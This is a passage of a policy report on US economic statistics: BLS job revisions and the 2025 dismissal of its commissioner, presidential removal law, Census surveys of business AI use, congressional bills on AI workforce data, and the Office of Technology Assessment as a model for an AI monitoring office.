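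The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) could avoid most revisions to its employment figures by waiting for more survey responses. The agency's *Revisions* explains that BLS publishes sooner because users want the earliest possible look at the labour market. BLS also routinely revises its figures for producer prices, productivity and job openings, and it announces many of the revisions in advance. Publishing early and revising later works only if the public understands that a revision is not a sign of tampering.

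### How BLS estimates and revises the jobs figure

Each month BLS asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that included the 12th. Staff have 10 to 16 days to collect answers before they calculate the first estimate. In 2024, about 60% of participating employers answered in time. The share rose to 89% for the second estimate and 91% for the third, which followed at one-month intervals.

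BLS compares only employers that reported in both months, so that a change in who answers isn't counted as a change in jobs. Suppose the employers that answered early had 10 million workers in April and 10.01 million in May, an increase of 0.1%. Applying that rate to a national total of 159 million gives 159,000 new jobs. If the employers that answered late had 5 million workers in both months, growth across the whole group is only 0.067%, and the estimate falls to 106,000.

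The revision of 53,000 in this example is close to the real average, and nobody made a mistake. Employment changed differently at the employers that reported late than at those that reported early. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revisions to jobs numbers* attributes most changes between estimates to such differences.

The real calculation includes two more steps. The survey misses businesses too new to be in the sample, and closed businesses don't respond, so BLS estimates the effect of openings and closings from past patterns. This usually makes the first estimate more accurate but can make it less accurate when the economy changes direction. The agency also removes regular seasonal changes, such as ski resorts hiring for the winter.

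Once a year, BLS corrects the survey using unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly every worker in the country. This correction, called a benchmark revision, can be much larger than the monthly ones. It comes late because the tax records take months to arrive.

### The revisions of 1 August 2025

On 3 July 2025 BLS estimated that the economy had gained 147,000 jobs in June. In the Department of Labor's *Secretary Chavez-DeRemer statement on June jobs report* (2025), the labor secretary, Lori Chavez-DeRemer, credited the president's agenda for the gain. Four weeks later BLS cut its estimate to 14,000.

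The table shows each estimate for May and June. The Journalist's Resource gives the first figure for May, and *July Employment Report* (Calculated Risk, 2025) quotes the BLS announcement of the August revisions.

| Month | First estimate | Second estimate | Third estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | 139,000 (June) | 144,000 (July) | 19,000 (1 August) |
| June 2025 | 147,000 (July) | 14,000 (1 August) | −13,000 (September) |

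The August report lowered estimated job growth by 125,000 for May and 133,000 for June, or 258,000 in total. Average growth over the two months fell from about 146,000 jobs a month to about 17,000, so a labour market that had looked healthy now looked stagnant. But the revision equalled only about 0.16% of all jobs in the country. Monthly job growth is a small difference between two very large totals, so a small percentage error in either total can change it greatly.

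The Congressional Research Service traces nearly half of the revisions to government employers, mainly state and local education. Government bodies often report too late for the first estimate. The estimate for May fell by 120,000 between its first and third versions, more than twice the usual revision but far from a record. BLS lowered its figure for March 2020, when the pandemic began, by 672,000 and raised the one for November 2021 by 437,000.

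### The dismissal and the accusations

Later on 1 August, Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, an economist whom President Biden had appointed. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces his two posts. In one, he said that day's numbers were "RIGGED" to make Republicans and himself look bad. In the other, he accused McEntarfer of faking figures before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris. He wrote that BLS had overstated job growth by about 818,000 in March 2024 and by 112,000 in August and September.

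The administration has never presented evidence for either accusation, and the dates are strong evidence against the accusation about the election. BLS itself announced the 818,000 figure in August 2024, as a preliminary benchmark revision, and the 112,000 figure on 1 November, four days before the vote. An agency trying to help Harris would have had strong reason to withhold both.

BLS's later reports also make the claim about the August 2025 report hard to believe. If McEntarfer had pushed the June figure down, her replacement should have been able to correct it upwards. Instead, the September report, issued under an acting commissioner, revised June's gain of 14,000 jobs to a loss of 13,000. BLS later reported job losses in several other months.

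A fairer complaint would have been that investors and officials were acting on first estimates that could change a great deal. The Joint Economic Committee of Congress has set out the two ways to shrink the revisions, which are to persuade more employers to answer early or to get better at estimating the missing answers, and changing the commissioner does neither.

A third way is to publish later. The government shutdown of autumn 2025 tested this by accident, because BLS gave employers extra time to respond. According to Treasury & Risk's *Question of speed vs accuracy of US jobs data rekindled* (2025), 80.2% of them answered in time for the first September estimate, and BLS later lowered that estimate by only 11,000 jobs. One month is weak evidence, and users had to wait several weeks longer. An AI monitoring office would face the same choice, but it could delay more easily because few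 businesses would need its figures by a particular morning.

### The law on removing an agency head

The president appoints the BLS commissioner to a four-year term with the Senate's consent. The law lists no grounds for removal, so a president doesn't need to give a reason. A fixed term limits how long officials can serve without reappointment, but doesn't stop the president from dismissing them earlier. The Supreme Court accepted in *Parsons v. United States* (1897) that a president could dismiss a federal prosecutor partway through a four-year term.

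Commissioners had kept their jobs mainly because presidents customarily let them finish their terms. Beach, a Trump appointee, served for more than two years under Biden. Trump's dismissal of McEntarfer broke with that custom but was probably legal.

An obvious remedy, a law letting the president remove the commissioner only for a good reason such as neglect of duty, is now much harder to defend. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down this kind of protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that Congress had relied on when it created independent commissions.

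The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be free to dismiss anyone who exercises it on his behalf. The Federal Trade Commission plainly exercises that power, because it makes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues them in federal court. The Court declined to say exactly where executive power ends, but it accepted that some offices have none. It contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress legislate.

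An AI monitoring office that relied on public information and voluntary reports would have a reasonable case for protecting its head from dismissal at will. The case would be much weaker if the office could order AI companies to answer its questions and fine or sue those that refused, because the Supreme Court treats enforcing a law against private parties as executive power. Congress may therefore have to choose between an office that can compel answers and one whose head the president can't dismiss at will.

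Congress could try to get both by splitting the work. The office would write the questions and publish the results, while the Justice Department took companies that didn't respond to court. The EIA already needs the Attorney General to seek an injunction. But a judge might decide that ordering a company to fill in a form is itself executive power, and a president who disliked the survey could tell the Justice Department not to enforce it. Alternatively, the office could work for Congress, since the *Slaughter* opinion leaves Congress free to set up independent bodies to assist with its own functions.

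The Federal Reserve is the main exception so far. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld job protection for the Fed's governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI office would have no such tradition.

Congress can protect an agency in other ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. A law could fix release dates, require career staff to approve every figure, and require public notice before any change of method. A president could still dismiss the office's head, but the replacement would have to follow the same rules. For agencies run by several commissioners, Congress can also set a quorum, the minimum number who must be in place before the agency can act.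 A quorum rule would suit a statistical office badly because a few vacancies could stop it from publishing anything.

### BLS since the dismissal

Senate confirmation acted as a check on who replaced McEntarfer. Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised BLS, then withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy commissioner, ran the agency for a year in the meantime.

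On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47. He is an inflation specialist who had worked at BLS since 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers when Trump nominated him. The close vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of him, because they voted on dozens of nominees at once. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that BLS would announce it in advance with the supporting research. A few hours before the vote, the agency had published its largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal, but Matsumoto kept his job.

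The agency he took over had lost about a fifth of its staff in two years. Mutikani reports an estimate that more than a third of senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. BLS has begun hiring, but mostly for entry-level jobs. In August the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees labour policy called for a hearing on the staff losses (Heckman, 2026, *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal data under new scrutiny*).

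BLS had already been underfunded for years under both parties before McEntarfer's dismissal. Its budget for fiscal 2025 was $704 million, and that year a shortage of resources forced it to collect fewer prices for the consumer price index and to stop publishing about 350 of its producer price indexes. A few months before the dismissal, the Trump administration had also disbanded the outside boards that advised BLS and the Commerce Department on economic data.

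The 43-day government shutdown in 2025 left permanent gaps in BLS data. BLS published no unemployment rate for October, the first such gap in its history, and no monthly inflation rates for October or November. It could still publish the October jobs figure because employers kept sending in their payroll numbers electronically while it was closed. Payroll records still exist weeks later, but interviewers can't go back and observe what a shop was charging in October. An AI office could reduce the risk of similar gaps by asking for information that companies already record automatically.

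Evidence about public trust is mostly indirect. Private economists said they were worried after McEntarfer's dismissal, but investors kept trading on BLS figures and businesses kept using them. Erica Groshen, commissioner from 2013 to 2017, said she was "much less worried" about Matsumoto's appointment than she had been about Antoni's nomination.

Groshen's remaining concern was a plan to reclassify about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy, which would make them easier to dismiss. She argued that statisticians produce numbers that affect policy but don't make policy, and feared that the administration would ignore the difference. Reclassifying statisticians could do more harm than dismissing a commissioner, because BLS's main defence has been that the people who calculate the figures don't owe their jobs to the president.

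### What the loss of trust may have cost

Groshen also wrote *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, published in April 2026, with Nicholas Bloom, Duncan Hobbs and Michael Strain. They used McEntarfer's dismissal to estimate what trust in official figures is worth. Their paper is an event study, which compares a measure just before and just after a sudden event.

The Economic Policy Uncertainty Index tracks the share of newspaper articles that contain terms related to uncertainty about economic policy. It averaged 251.2 in the week before 1 August 2025 and 378.0 in the week that began that day, a rise of 126.8 points, or about 50%. In data going back to 1985, only four jobs reports coincided with a bigger rise.

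Two other events on 1 August could have raised uncertainty. One was the revisions, which were alarming in themselves, so Bloom and colleagues used the earlier reports to estimate how much the index normally rises after revisions of that size. The typical rise was only about 8 points, and subtracting it left 118.4.

Adriana Kugler also resigned from the Federal Reserve's board that afternoon. To separate the effects of the two events, the economists searched Google News for articles from that week. They found 400 that mentioned McEntarfer and 168 that mentioned Kugler, which would attribute about 70% of the remaining rise to the dismissal. They preferred a stricter test based on articles containing the word "uncertainty". Of 253 such articles, 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or BLS, so they attributed 18.6% of the rise, or 22 points, to the dismissal.

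The next step was to turn 22 points into money, using an earlier study by Scott Baker, Bloom and Steven Davis:

1. The earlier study associated a 90-point rise lasting a month with a 1.1% fall in industrial production.
2. A 22-point rise is about a quarter as large, so it implies a fall of about 0.27%.
3. The rise in August 2025 was measured over one week, so Bloom and colleagues multiplied by 12/52, which gives about 0.06%.
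4. They applied that percentage to the whole economy, then worth about $31.1 trillion a year, and got a loss of $19.3 billion.

A similar calculation for employment gives a loss of about 31,000 jobs. The paper rounds the economic loss to $20 billion, compares it with BLS's $704 million budget, and concludes that trust is worth about $25 for every $1 spent on the agency. The unrounded figures give about $27.

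The table shows how much the result depends on the share of the rise that the dismissal caused. The last column shows each loss divided by the BLS budget.

| Share attributed to the dismissal | Rise in the index | Economic loss | Loss per $1 of budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it, after allowing for the revisions | 118.4 | $103.9 billion | $148 |
| 70%, from articles on McEntarfer and Kugler | 83.4 | $73.2 billion | $104 |
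| 18.6%, from articles on uncertainty (preferred) | 22.0 | $19.3 billion | $27 |

The 18.6% share is also the hardest number to defend. Trump set new tariffs on dozens of countries on the evening of 31 July, so the following week brought a lot of other uncertain news. The stricter test allows for this, but it may overstate the share because it counts any article about uncertainty that mentions BLS, including those only about the weak jobs report. The share may also be too low, because many of the 253 articles would have appeared in any week and so were not part of the increase.

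The conversion to money probably makes the loss look too large. Industrial production covers factories, mines and utilities, which shrink far more in a downturn than services such as health care, yet the paper applies the same percentage fall to the whole economy. It also multiplies that fall by a full year's output, as if the fall lasted all year. Some of the lost activity may only have been delayed, since a company that postpones an investment in August can still make it in October. Bloom and colleagues reply that distrust may last longer than the headlines, and that some research and training projects never happen if a company doesn't start them on time.

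They consider the estimate conservative, because the public lost only some of its trust and BLS provides many other benefits. Groshen has an interest in the agency's reputation, and the paper thanks McEntarfer for comments, but the arithmetic is simple enough for sceptics to redo with their own assumptions. Even a tenth of the estimated loss would be nearly three times BLS's annual budget.

The ratio of $25 to $1 doesn't mean that another dollar for BLS would add $25 to the economy, because the loss came from a dismissal that a larger budget wouldn't have prevented. The ratio also doesn't apply to an AI monitoring office, whose figures would not guide interest rates or pensions.

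### Quality can fall without interference

BLS's payroll survey was deteriorating well before August 2025. The share of selected employers that agree to take part and provide data fell from about 58% before 2020 to 43% in 2024. Federal law doesn't require employers to answer this survey, although a few states do.

The Congressional Research Service explains that the falling response rate didn't cause the revisions that angered Trump. Monthly revisions come from employers that take part but answer late, so an employer that refuses altogether doesn't contribute to them. If the employers that refuse are growing more slowly than those that take part, all three monthly estimates will be too high, and the error won't show up until the tax records arrive.

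Recent benchmark revisions are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (Baker 2026) reports that BLS lowered its estimate of job growth by 598,000 for the year to March 2024 and by 898,000 for the following year. The second revision averages 75,000 jobs a month, about the same as the job growth BLS first reported for July 2025. Mistakes in estimating how many businesses had opened and closed could also explain part of these revisions. The preliminary revision for the year to March 2026 was only 79,000, which Baker thinks may be partly due to lower immigration.

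Britain had a more serious failure. The Office for National Statistics calculates the unemployment rate from its Labour Force Survey of households. The survey's response rate fell from around 40% before the pandemic to about 17% in 2023. That October, the office suspended the survey's main estimates because they were no longer reliable. It brought them back in February 2024, labelled as in development. In the meantime, the Bank of England set interest rates without a dependable measure of unemployment. No minister had interfered with the figures. In a 2025 review, the former civil servant Robert Devereux attributed most of the problems with Britain's economic statistics to the office's own performance.

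## Adding AI questions to existing government surveys

Congress could have the existing statistical agencies measure AI as part of their ordinary work instead of creating an AI monitoring office. BLS and the Census Bureau already survey hundreds of thousands of businesses and households, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses such data to calculate GDP. In its AI Action Plan, the administration calls on all three to study AI's effects on the labour market. Congress has also told BLS, in a directive attached to the 2026 budget, to track the jobs that AI creates and destroys, according to *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank.

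### What the agencies collect now

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey produces the most frequent official figures on AI. The bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses with employees, divides them into six panels and contacts a different panel every two weeks, so each business gets the form once every 12 weeks for a year. The form has 16 core questions and takes about ten minutes, according to PolicyRisk's *Census Wants to Keep Asking Businesses About the Future*. One question asks whether the business used AI in the last two weeks, and another whether it expects to in the next six months.

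*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 24.6% of businesses used AI between 21 September and 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. The software developer Simon Willison averaged the last six surveys and found that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with fewer than five (*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026).

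Businesses' plans to use AI have predicted their later use fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use by the end of June was in line with that. The following winter, 22% expected to use it within six months. By early May, 19.8% were using it, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

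Only 10 to 15% of the businesses in each panel respond, according to *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag's essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. That still gives the bureau 20,000 to 30,000 responses every two weeks. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of only about half a percentage point. Non-response could cause a larger error. Suppose that 20% of businesses use AI. If 15% of those businesses responded but only 11.5% of the others did, the survey would show 24.6% using AI. The bureau can adjust for differences in size and industry between businesses that respond and those that don't, but not for differences in their interest in AI, which it can't observe.

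The bureau has twice added a longer set of AI questions, most recently from November 2025 to February 2026. It asked about 15 business functions, such as finance and customer service, and about AI's effect on jobs. The economist Alex Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of businesses saw no change in total employment because of AI, while 2.3% saw an increase and 2.0% a decrease (Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*). These are shares of businesses, so they don't show how many jobs AI added or removed.

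The Census Bureau's larger surveys are much slower. Its Annual Business Survey reaches between 300,000 and 850,000 businesses but asks about AI only in some years. The bureau released the AI answers for 2020–2022 in autumn 2024. The 2025 edition of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey is due to include a question on AI spending. FAI's *comments on revision to the annual integrated economic survey* support collecting a dollar figure, but warn that companies may struggle to separate AI from other software as suppliers build it into their products. The bureau released that survey's 2024 results in November 2026, according to Newsroom America. At the same pace, the first spending figures would appear in late 2027.

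Household figures can also be slow to appear. In June 2025 the bureau found that 57% of adults lived in a household where someone had recently used AI, but it did not publish the figure until April 2026 (USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026)).

### Two changes to one question

The Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since September 2023, but its results don't form one continuous series because the wording of the question changed. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". Since then, it has asked whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions". A builder who used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could have answered no to the old question but would have to answer yes to the new one.

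The reported share jumped from about 10% to 17%, but very little of that can have been real growth. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that under the old wording the share rose by 68% in the year to September 2025, from about 6% to 10%. At that rate, two more months would have added less than one percentage point.

A Census economist opposed broadening the bureau's question about business AI use because the change would stop researchers from following the trend since 2023, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Ramp, which sells expense management software and publishes its own index of AI use, supported the change. The bureau probably had good reason to make it, since the old question missed a lot of use in offices. It would have been better to ask the broad question from the start.

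The second change had a political cause. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)). From 19 October the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". It also changed the question's examples, replacing machine learning and voice recognition with uses such as pricing and marketing.

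By early December, the share of businesses that said they didn't know whether they used the technology had risen to 13.9%, but nobody has established that the new name caused the increase (IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026)). The bureau could test this by sending the old question to a random part of one panel and the new question to the rest, if the order allows it. The new examples would still complicate the comparison unless the bureau tested them separately.

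The Trust Regulation is supposed to leave such choices to the statistical agency. The order applied to the whole executive branch, though *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still write "AI". But the Census Bureau was using the new wording 20 days after Trump signed the order. By contrast, it tested how people understood its second set of AI questions before using them. A new AI monitoring office inside the executive branch would have had to follow the same order.

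### Why estimates of AI use differ

Goldschlag found that estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 ranged from 9% to 78%. The table shows how much the estimates depend on who answers and what counts as use. The second figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), and the executive survey comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026).

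| Source | Who answers | What it measures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census Bureau | Businesses of all sizes | Businesses using AI in any function | 18% (end of 2025) |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | The same businesses | Share of employment at businesses using AI | 32% (November 2025 to January 2026) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | People using generative AI for work | 41% (November 2025) |
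| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | Firms actively using AI | 69% (published February 2026) |
| Ramp | None; payment records | Ramp's customers paying for AI | 48% (February 2026) |

Weighting by employment matters because large businesses use AI more. If one business with 40 workers uses AI and four with 15 workers each don't, only 20% of the businesses use it, but 40% of the workers are employed at one that does. Some of those 40 workers may never use it themselves.

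Executives may know more about their company's technology than whoever fills in the Census form, though Goldschlag notes that researchers disagree about this. A "yes" answer can also reflect very little use. More than two thirds of the executives in the four-country survey used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

### The BLS survey planned for January 2027

BLS's main surveys of jobs and wages contain no questions about AI. Researchers instead use estimates of how exposed each occupation is to AI to check whether exposed workers are losing jobs faster than others. This method doesn't show whether those workers use AI.

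The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) plans to add questions about AI to its American Time Use Survey, in which people record everything they did over 24 hours. The new questions would run for two years from January 2027. The answers would show whether people used AI tools and for which tasks, how use differs between groups and occupations, and how it relates to time spent on work, study, chores and leisure. In July 2026 BLS was taking public comments and still needed approval from the White House budget office, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch*.

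This should reveal more than another count of users. If people who use AI for housework spend less time on housework, the diaries may show what they do with the rest of the day. But busy people may be more likely to use AI, so a difference in hours wouldn't prove that AI caused it. People will also leave out AI they don't notice, such as a feature built into accounting software. Two years is also a short time to measure a technology whose effects may take much longer to appear.

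### The bills in Congress

Several bills would make AI measurement a legal duty or bring in new data from companies. The table compares four of them. None appears to have become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | Source of data | Must companies answer? | Timing | Introduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI DATA Act (S. 4742) | Existing BLS and Census surveys | No new duty | Business survey results every quarter; annual report | June 2026 |
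| AWARE Act (H.R. 9381) | BLS statistics | No new duty | Collection begins within 18 months | June 2026 |
| Workforce Transparency Act (S. 4476) | Figures that companies and public bodies volunteer | No | Process ready within 180 days | May 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Hawley and Warner) | Reports on AI-related layoffs from large companies and federal agencies | Yes | Every quarter | November 2025 |

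The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026) would require the Census Bureau to publish AI results quarterly for ten years. The bureau already publishes them every two weeks, so the bill would mainly stop a future administration from dropping the questions. It would also strengthen the legal basis for several BLS surveys, because some are not expressly authorised by law, as its sponsor points out (Kelly (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026*). The bill authorises "such sums as may be necessary", so the agencies would get no money until Congress passed a separate spending bill.

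The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement Act* (2026), a shorter bill, would add "full and complete statistics" on the use of AI to BLS's duties but has no funding clause. BLS is already short of resources, so it might have to cut something else to comply. Both bills take their definition of AI from a 2020 law, which would keep the subject of the statistics fixed even if survey forms used a different term.

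The Workforce Transparency Act, proposed by Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd, would rely on voluntary reporting. Companies would remove personal details and combine their figures before sending them to a Labor Department database. Officials could not hold a refusal against a company, but could seek a court order against one that knowingly misrepresented its data (FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the bill, which would commit them to little, since they could decline to report. Because companies would combine the figures themselves, government statisticians would find it hard to spot mistakes in the underlying numbers.

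Warner's bill with Josh Hawley would require companies to report layoffs linked to AI, but it is hard to decide which layoffs those are. A company may cut staff after automating some tasks, losing a customer and moving an office in the same year. It may blame AI to look modern, or avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. Goldschlag thinks companies' own assessments are useful early on but will get worse, because the longer a company uses AI, the harder it is to separate AI's effects from those of its other changes.

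Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper back another bill, which would add questions to federal surveys and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff (Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026)). Employers can give a yes-or-no answer more easily than a count of jobs, but the public learns less from it.

### The Labor Department's agreements with AI companies

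The Labor Department has sought company data without waiting for Congress. In August 2026 the acting secretary, Keith Sonderling, said the department had signed memorandums of understanding with technology companies. He named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among those sharing data. "The government does not have the data," he said, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*.

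The companies' data are meant to show how businesses use AI and where the companies expect adoption to go. They would supplement BLS's figures, and Sonderling promised to publish the findings. But Axios does not report which data the companies will provide, when they will deliver them or how the data will be kept confidential. Who holds the data matters because CIPSEA protects only data collected under its pledge, and a company might share less with a department led by politicians than with BLS's career statisticians.

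Without published terms, it's also unclear who decides which findings to release. Sonderling doubts that AI will cause widespread job losses. A statistical agency with a fixed release date would have to publish its figures even if they contradicted him. The department has made no such commitment for the companies' data.

Even complete and honest data from these companies would describe only their customers. If OpenAI's sales to law firms doubled, more firms might be using AI, the same firms might be using it twice as much, or some might have switched from Google. Surveying a random sample of law firms would distinguish between these explanations, because the sample would include firms that use another supplier and firms that use no AI.

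People can easily forget this when they use Ramp's index. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of all businesses were paying for AI by September 2026, apparently based on Ramp's data. The Census Bureau's figure at about the same time was less than half as high. Goldschlag argues that Ramp's customers are too unusual to show national rates unless someone reweights the data to match the wider economy.

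Company records are far more detailed than the answers a ten-minute survey form could collect. In an early analysis of conversations with its Claude models, Anthropic found that software development and writing made up about half of use.

### The Brookings index

Brookings proposes combining the two kinds of data in a Generative AI Intensity Index, an idea it takes from the policy group SeedAI. It would work in four steps:

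1. AI providers count the tokens that their models process for customers, as they already do. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.
2. They convert the counts into a common unit, so that analysts can add text and images from different models together.
3. They sort the totals by industry and region, remove anything that identifies a customer, and send them to the government.
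4. Analysts combine the totals with surveys of businesses and workers, which show how many use AI in the first place.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the rules for counting. Customers would not have to fill in extra forms. Officials could see a surge of AI use in a field such as legal services well before an annual survey would show it.

The index's weak point is that it counts tokens. Some models write out long reasoning before they answer and may use ten times as many tokens as an older model for the same question. The index would then rise tenfold even though customers got the same number of answers. The standards could correct for this, but somebody would have to revise them with every important new model. The index would also miss companies that download a model and run it on their own machines.

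Sorting customers by industry is also difficult. The government assigns industry codes to individual workplaces, but an AI provider may know only which company pays the bill, and a large company can have many kinds of workplace. Goldschlag doubts that providers have enough information to sort customers on their own.

To improve GDP figures, Brookings has a slower plan in which BEA would track AI investment separately, as it did for the digital economy. When a business prepares its own data for an AI system or reorganises its work around one, national accounts usually record the spending as a running cost instead of an investment. This makes the economy's productive capacity look smaller than it is, and can make a business appear less productive while it is building something valuable. BEA would still need data from someone else's survey or from companies' accounts.

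### Linking records the government already holds

Goldschlag makes eleven recommendations for the existing agencies. Some would have the agencies ask about AI more often, but the most promising ones rely on records that employers already file. Every quarter, employers report their workers' pay to state unemployment insurance offices. The Census Bureau combines these reports into statistics on hiring, departures and earnings, with a delay of about nine months. Most states don't collect workers' occupations, though Washington state has started to.

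If the bureau had records of workers' occupations for the whole country, it could match them to businesses' answers about AI. It could then compare, for example, hiring of junior programmers at businesses that use AI with hiring at similar businesses that don't. This comparison would rely on records of what happened rather than managers' guesses about how many layoffs AI had caused. It still wouldn't prove cause, since businesses that adopt AI may already have been growing faster.

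FAI also favours adding occupations to wage records. This would be slow because the states control the records. Goldschlag would like BLS to add AI questions to its monthly survey of job openings, but FAI disagrees. Only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete that survey each month, and FAI fears that a longer form would drive some away. Its caution seems sensible because BLS already has a problem with declining response.

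Goldschlag would also let the Census Bureau match AI companies' customer lists to its own register of businesses, under its confidentiality rules. This could work better than either the Labor Department's agreements or the Brookings index alone, because the bureau would know which businesses were missing from the lists and what industries they were in. But it would need lists from most of the large providers, and he doesn't say what would persuade them to share such valuable data.

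### What existing surveys leave out

Adding questions to existing surveys is cheap and fairly quick. The Census Bureau already has a sample, staff and a form, and a business can answer one more question in seconds. The bureau can also get approval before the wording is final. In May 2025 the White House budget office approved the business survey for three years, including the planned AI questions, on condition that the bureau submit their final wording later (Census Bureau's *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub*). By contrast, the EIA's data centre survey needs a new form and will take well over a year from announcement to approval.

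But these surveys measure the spread of AI through the economy, which is only part of what an AI monitoring office would want to know. In the Census Bureau's results, a frontier developer that hands most of its programming to its own models and a dental practice that writes emails with a chatbot each count as one business that used AI. The figures would not change if the developer's models took over the rest of its research, or if it trained its next model with ten times as much compute. The surveys also don't measure what the models can do, which requires tests.

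Adding a question about compute to the business form wouldn't solve this. Sampling works because one restaurant can represent many others, but no other business can represent a frontier developer. Even with its very large sample, the Census Bureau has to withhold many detailed results, including about 28% of its state-level figures. To measure the developers, an existing agency would have to write a separate questionnaire and send it to all of them, which is the job a new office would be created to do.

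## The Office of Technology Assessment: how it worked, why it closed and what followed

Congress could put an AI monitoring office in the legislative branch, where the president couldn't dismiss its head. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had the same protection from 1974 to 1995, when it studied subjects from missile defence to medicine and reported to congressional committees. The president couldn't hold back its reports either, but Congress closed it by ending its funding.

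OTA's staff examined one technology at a time, working from existing research, government records and the views of outside experts. They produced about 750 full assessments, background papers, case studies and other documents. Unlike a statistical agency, OTA ran no regular surveys, published no data series and had no calendar of release dates. It is therefore of little use as a model for collecting data, but its history shows a good deal about how a technical office wins and loses the support of politicians.

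### How Congress designed it

In the 1960s members of Congress were voting on expensive space and weapons programmes that few of them could judge. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often took expert advice from the same scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend the money, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) by the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Many people also saw the Office of Technology Assessment as part of an effort by Congress to reassert itself against President Nixon. Opponents replied that CRS or GAO, Congress's auditor, could do the job more cheaply, an argument that was made again in 1995.

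The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 required OTA to give Congress early indications of the probable good and bad effects of technologies. It put a board of six senators and six representatives in charge, with three from each party in each chamber, so neither party could outvote the other, whichever controlled Congress. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director sooner. An advisory council consisted of the heads of GAO and CRS and ten members of the public, mostly scientists and engineers.

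A committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board could request a study. Chairs could pass on requests from the senior member of the minority party or from a majority of the committee. An ordinary member of Congress had no right to request one.

Executive departments had to give OTA any information or statistics it asked for. The board could also subpoena documents and witnesses by majority vote, which required at least one member from each party if all 12 members voted. These powers suited an investigation of a single subject, but they didn't require anyone to report figures regularly, as the EIA requires of oil companies. The act also barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities. An AI office with the same powers and limits might obtain a developer's test results once, but it couldn't run the tests itself or easily build a quarterly series.

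OTA's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, although its inflation-adjusted budget peaked in 1992. From 1985, Congress capped the permanent staff at 143, and contractors brought the total to around 200 in the later years.

The balanced board didn't keep OTA out of trouble at first. By 1977, the founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). Board members also had their own aides working inside OTA. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, made it a priority to stay out of party fights.

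### From request to report

A full assessment usually went through these steps:

1. A committee chair asked for a study and the board decided whether to approve it. OTA received many more requests than it could accept.
2. Staff worked out the questions, often with contractors they had hired early for this purpose. They also set up an advisory panel that included experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another.
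3. Staff and contractors gathered the evidence and wrote a draft, which outside experts reviewed.
4. OTA gave the report to the committee and made a summary available to every member of Congress. It could also publish the report unless there was a reason for secrecy, such as national security.

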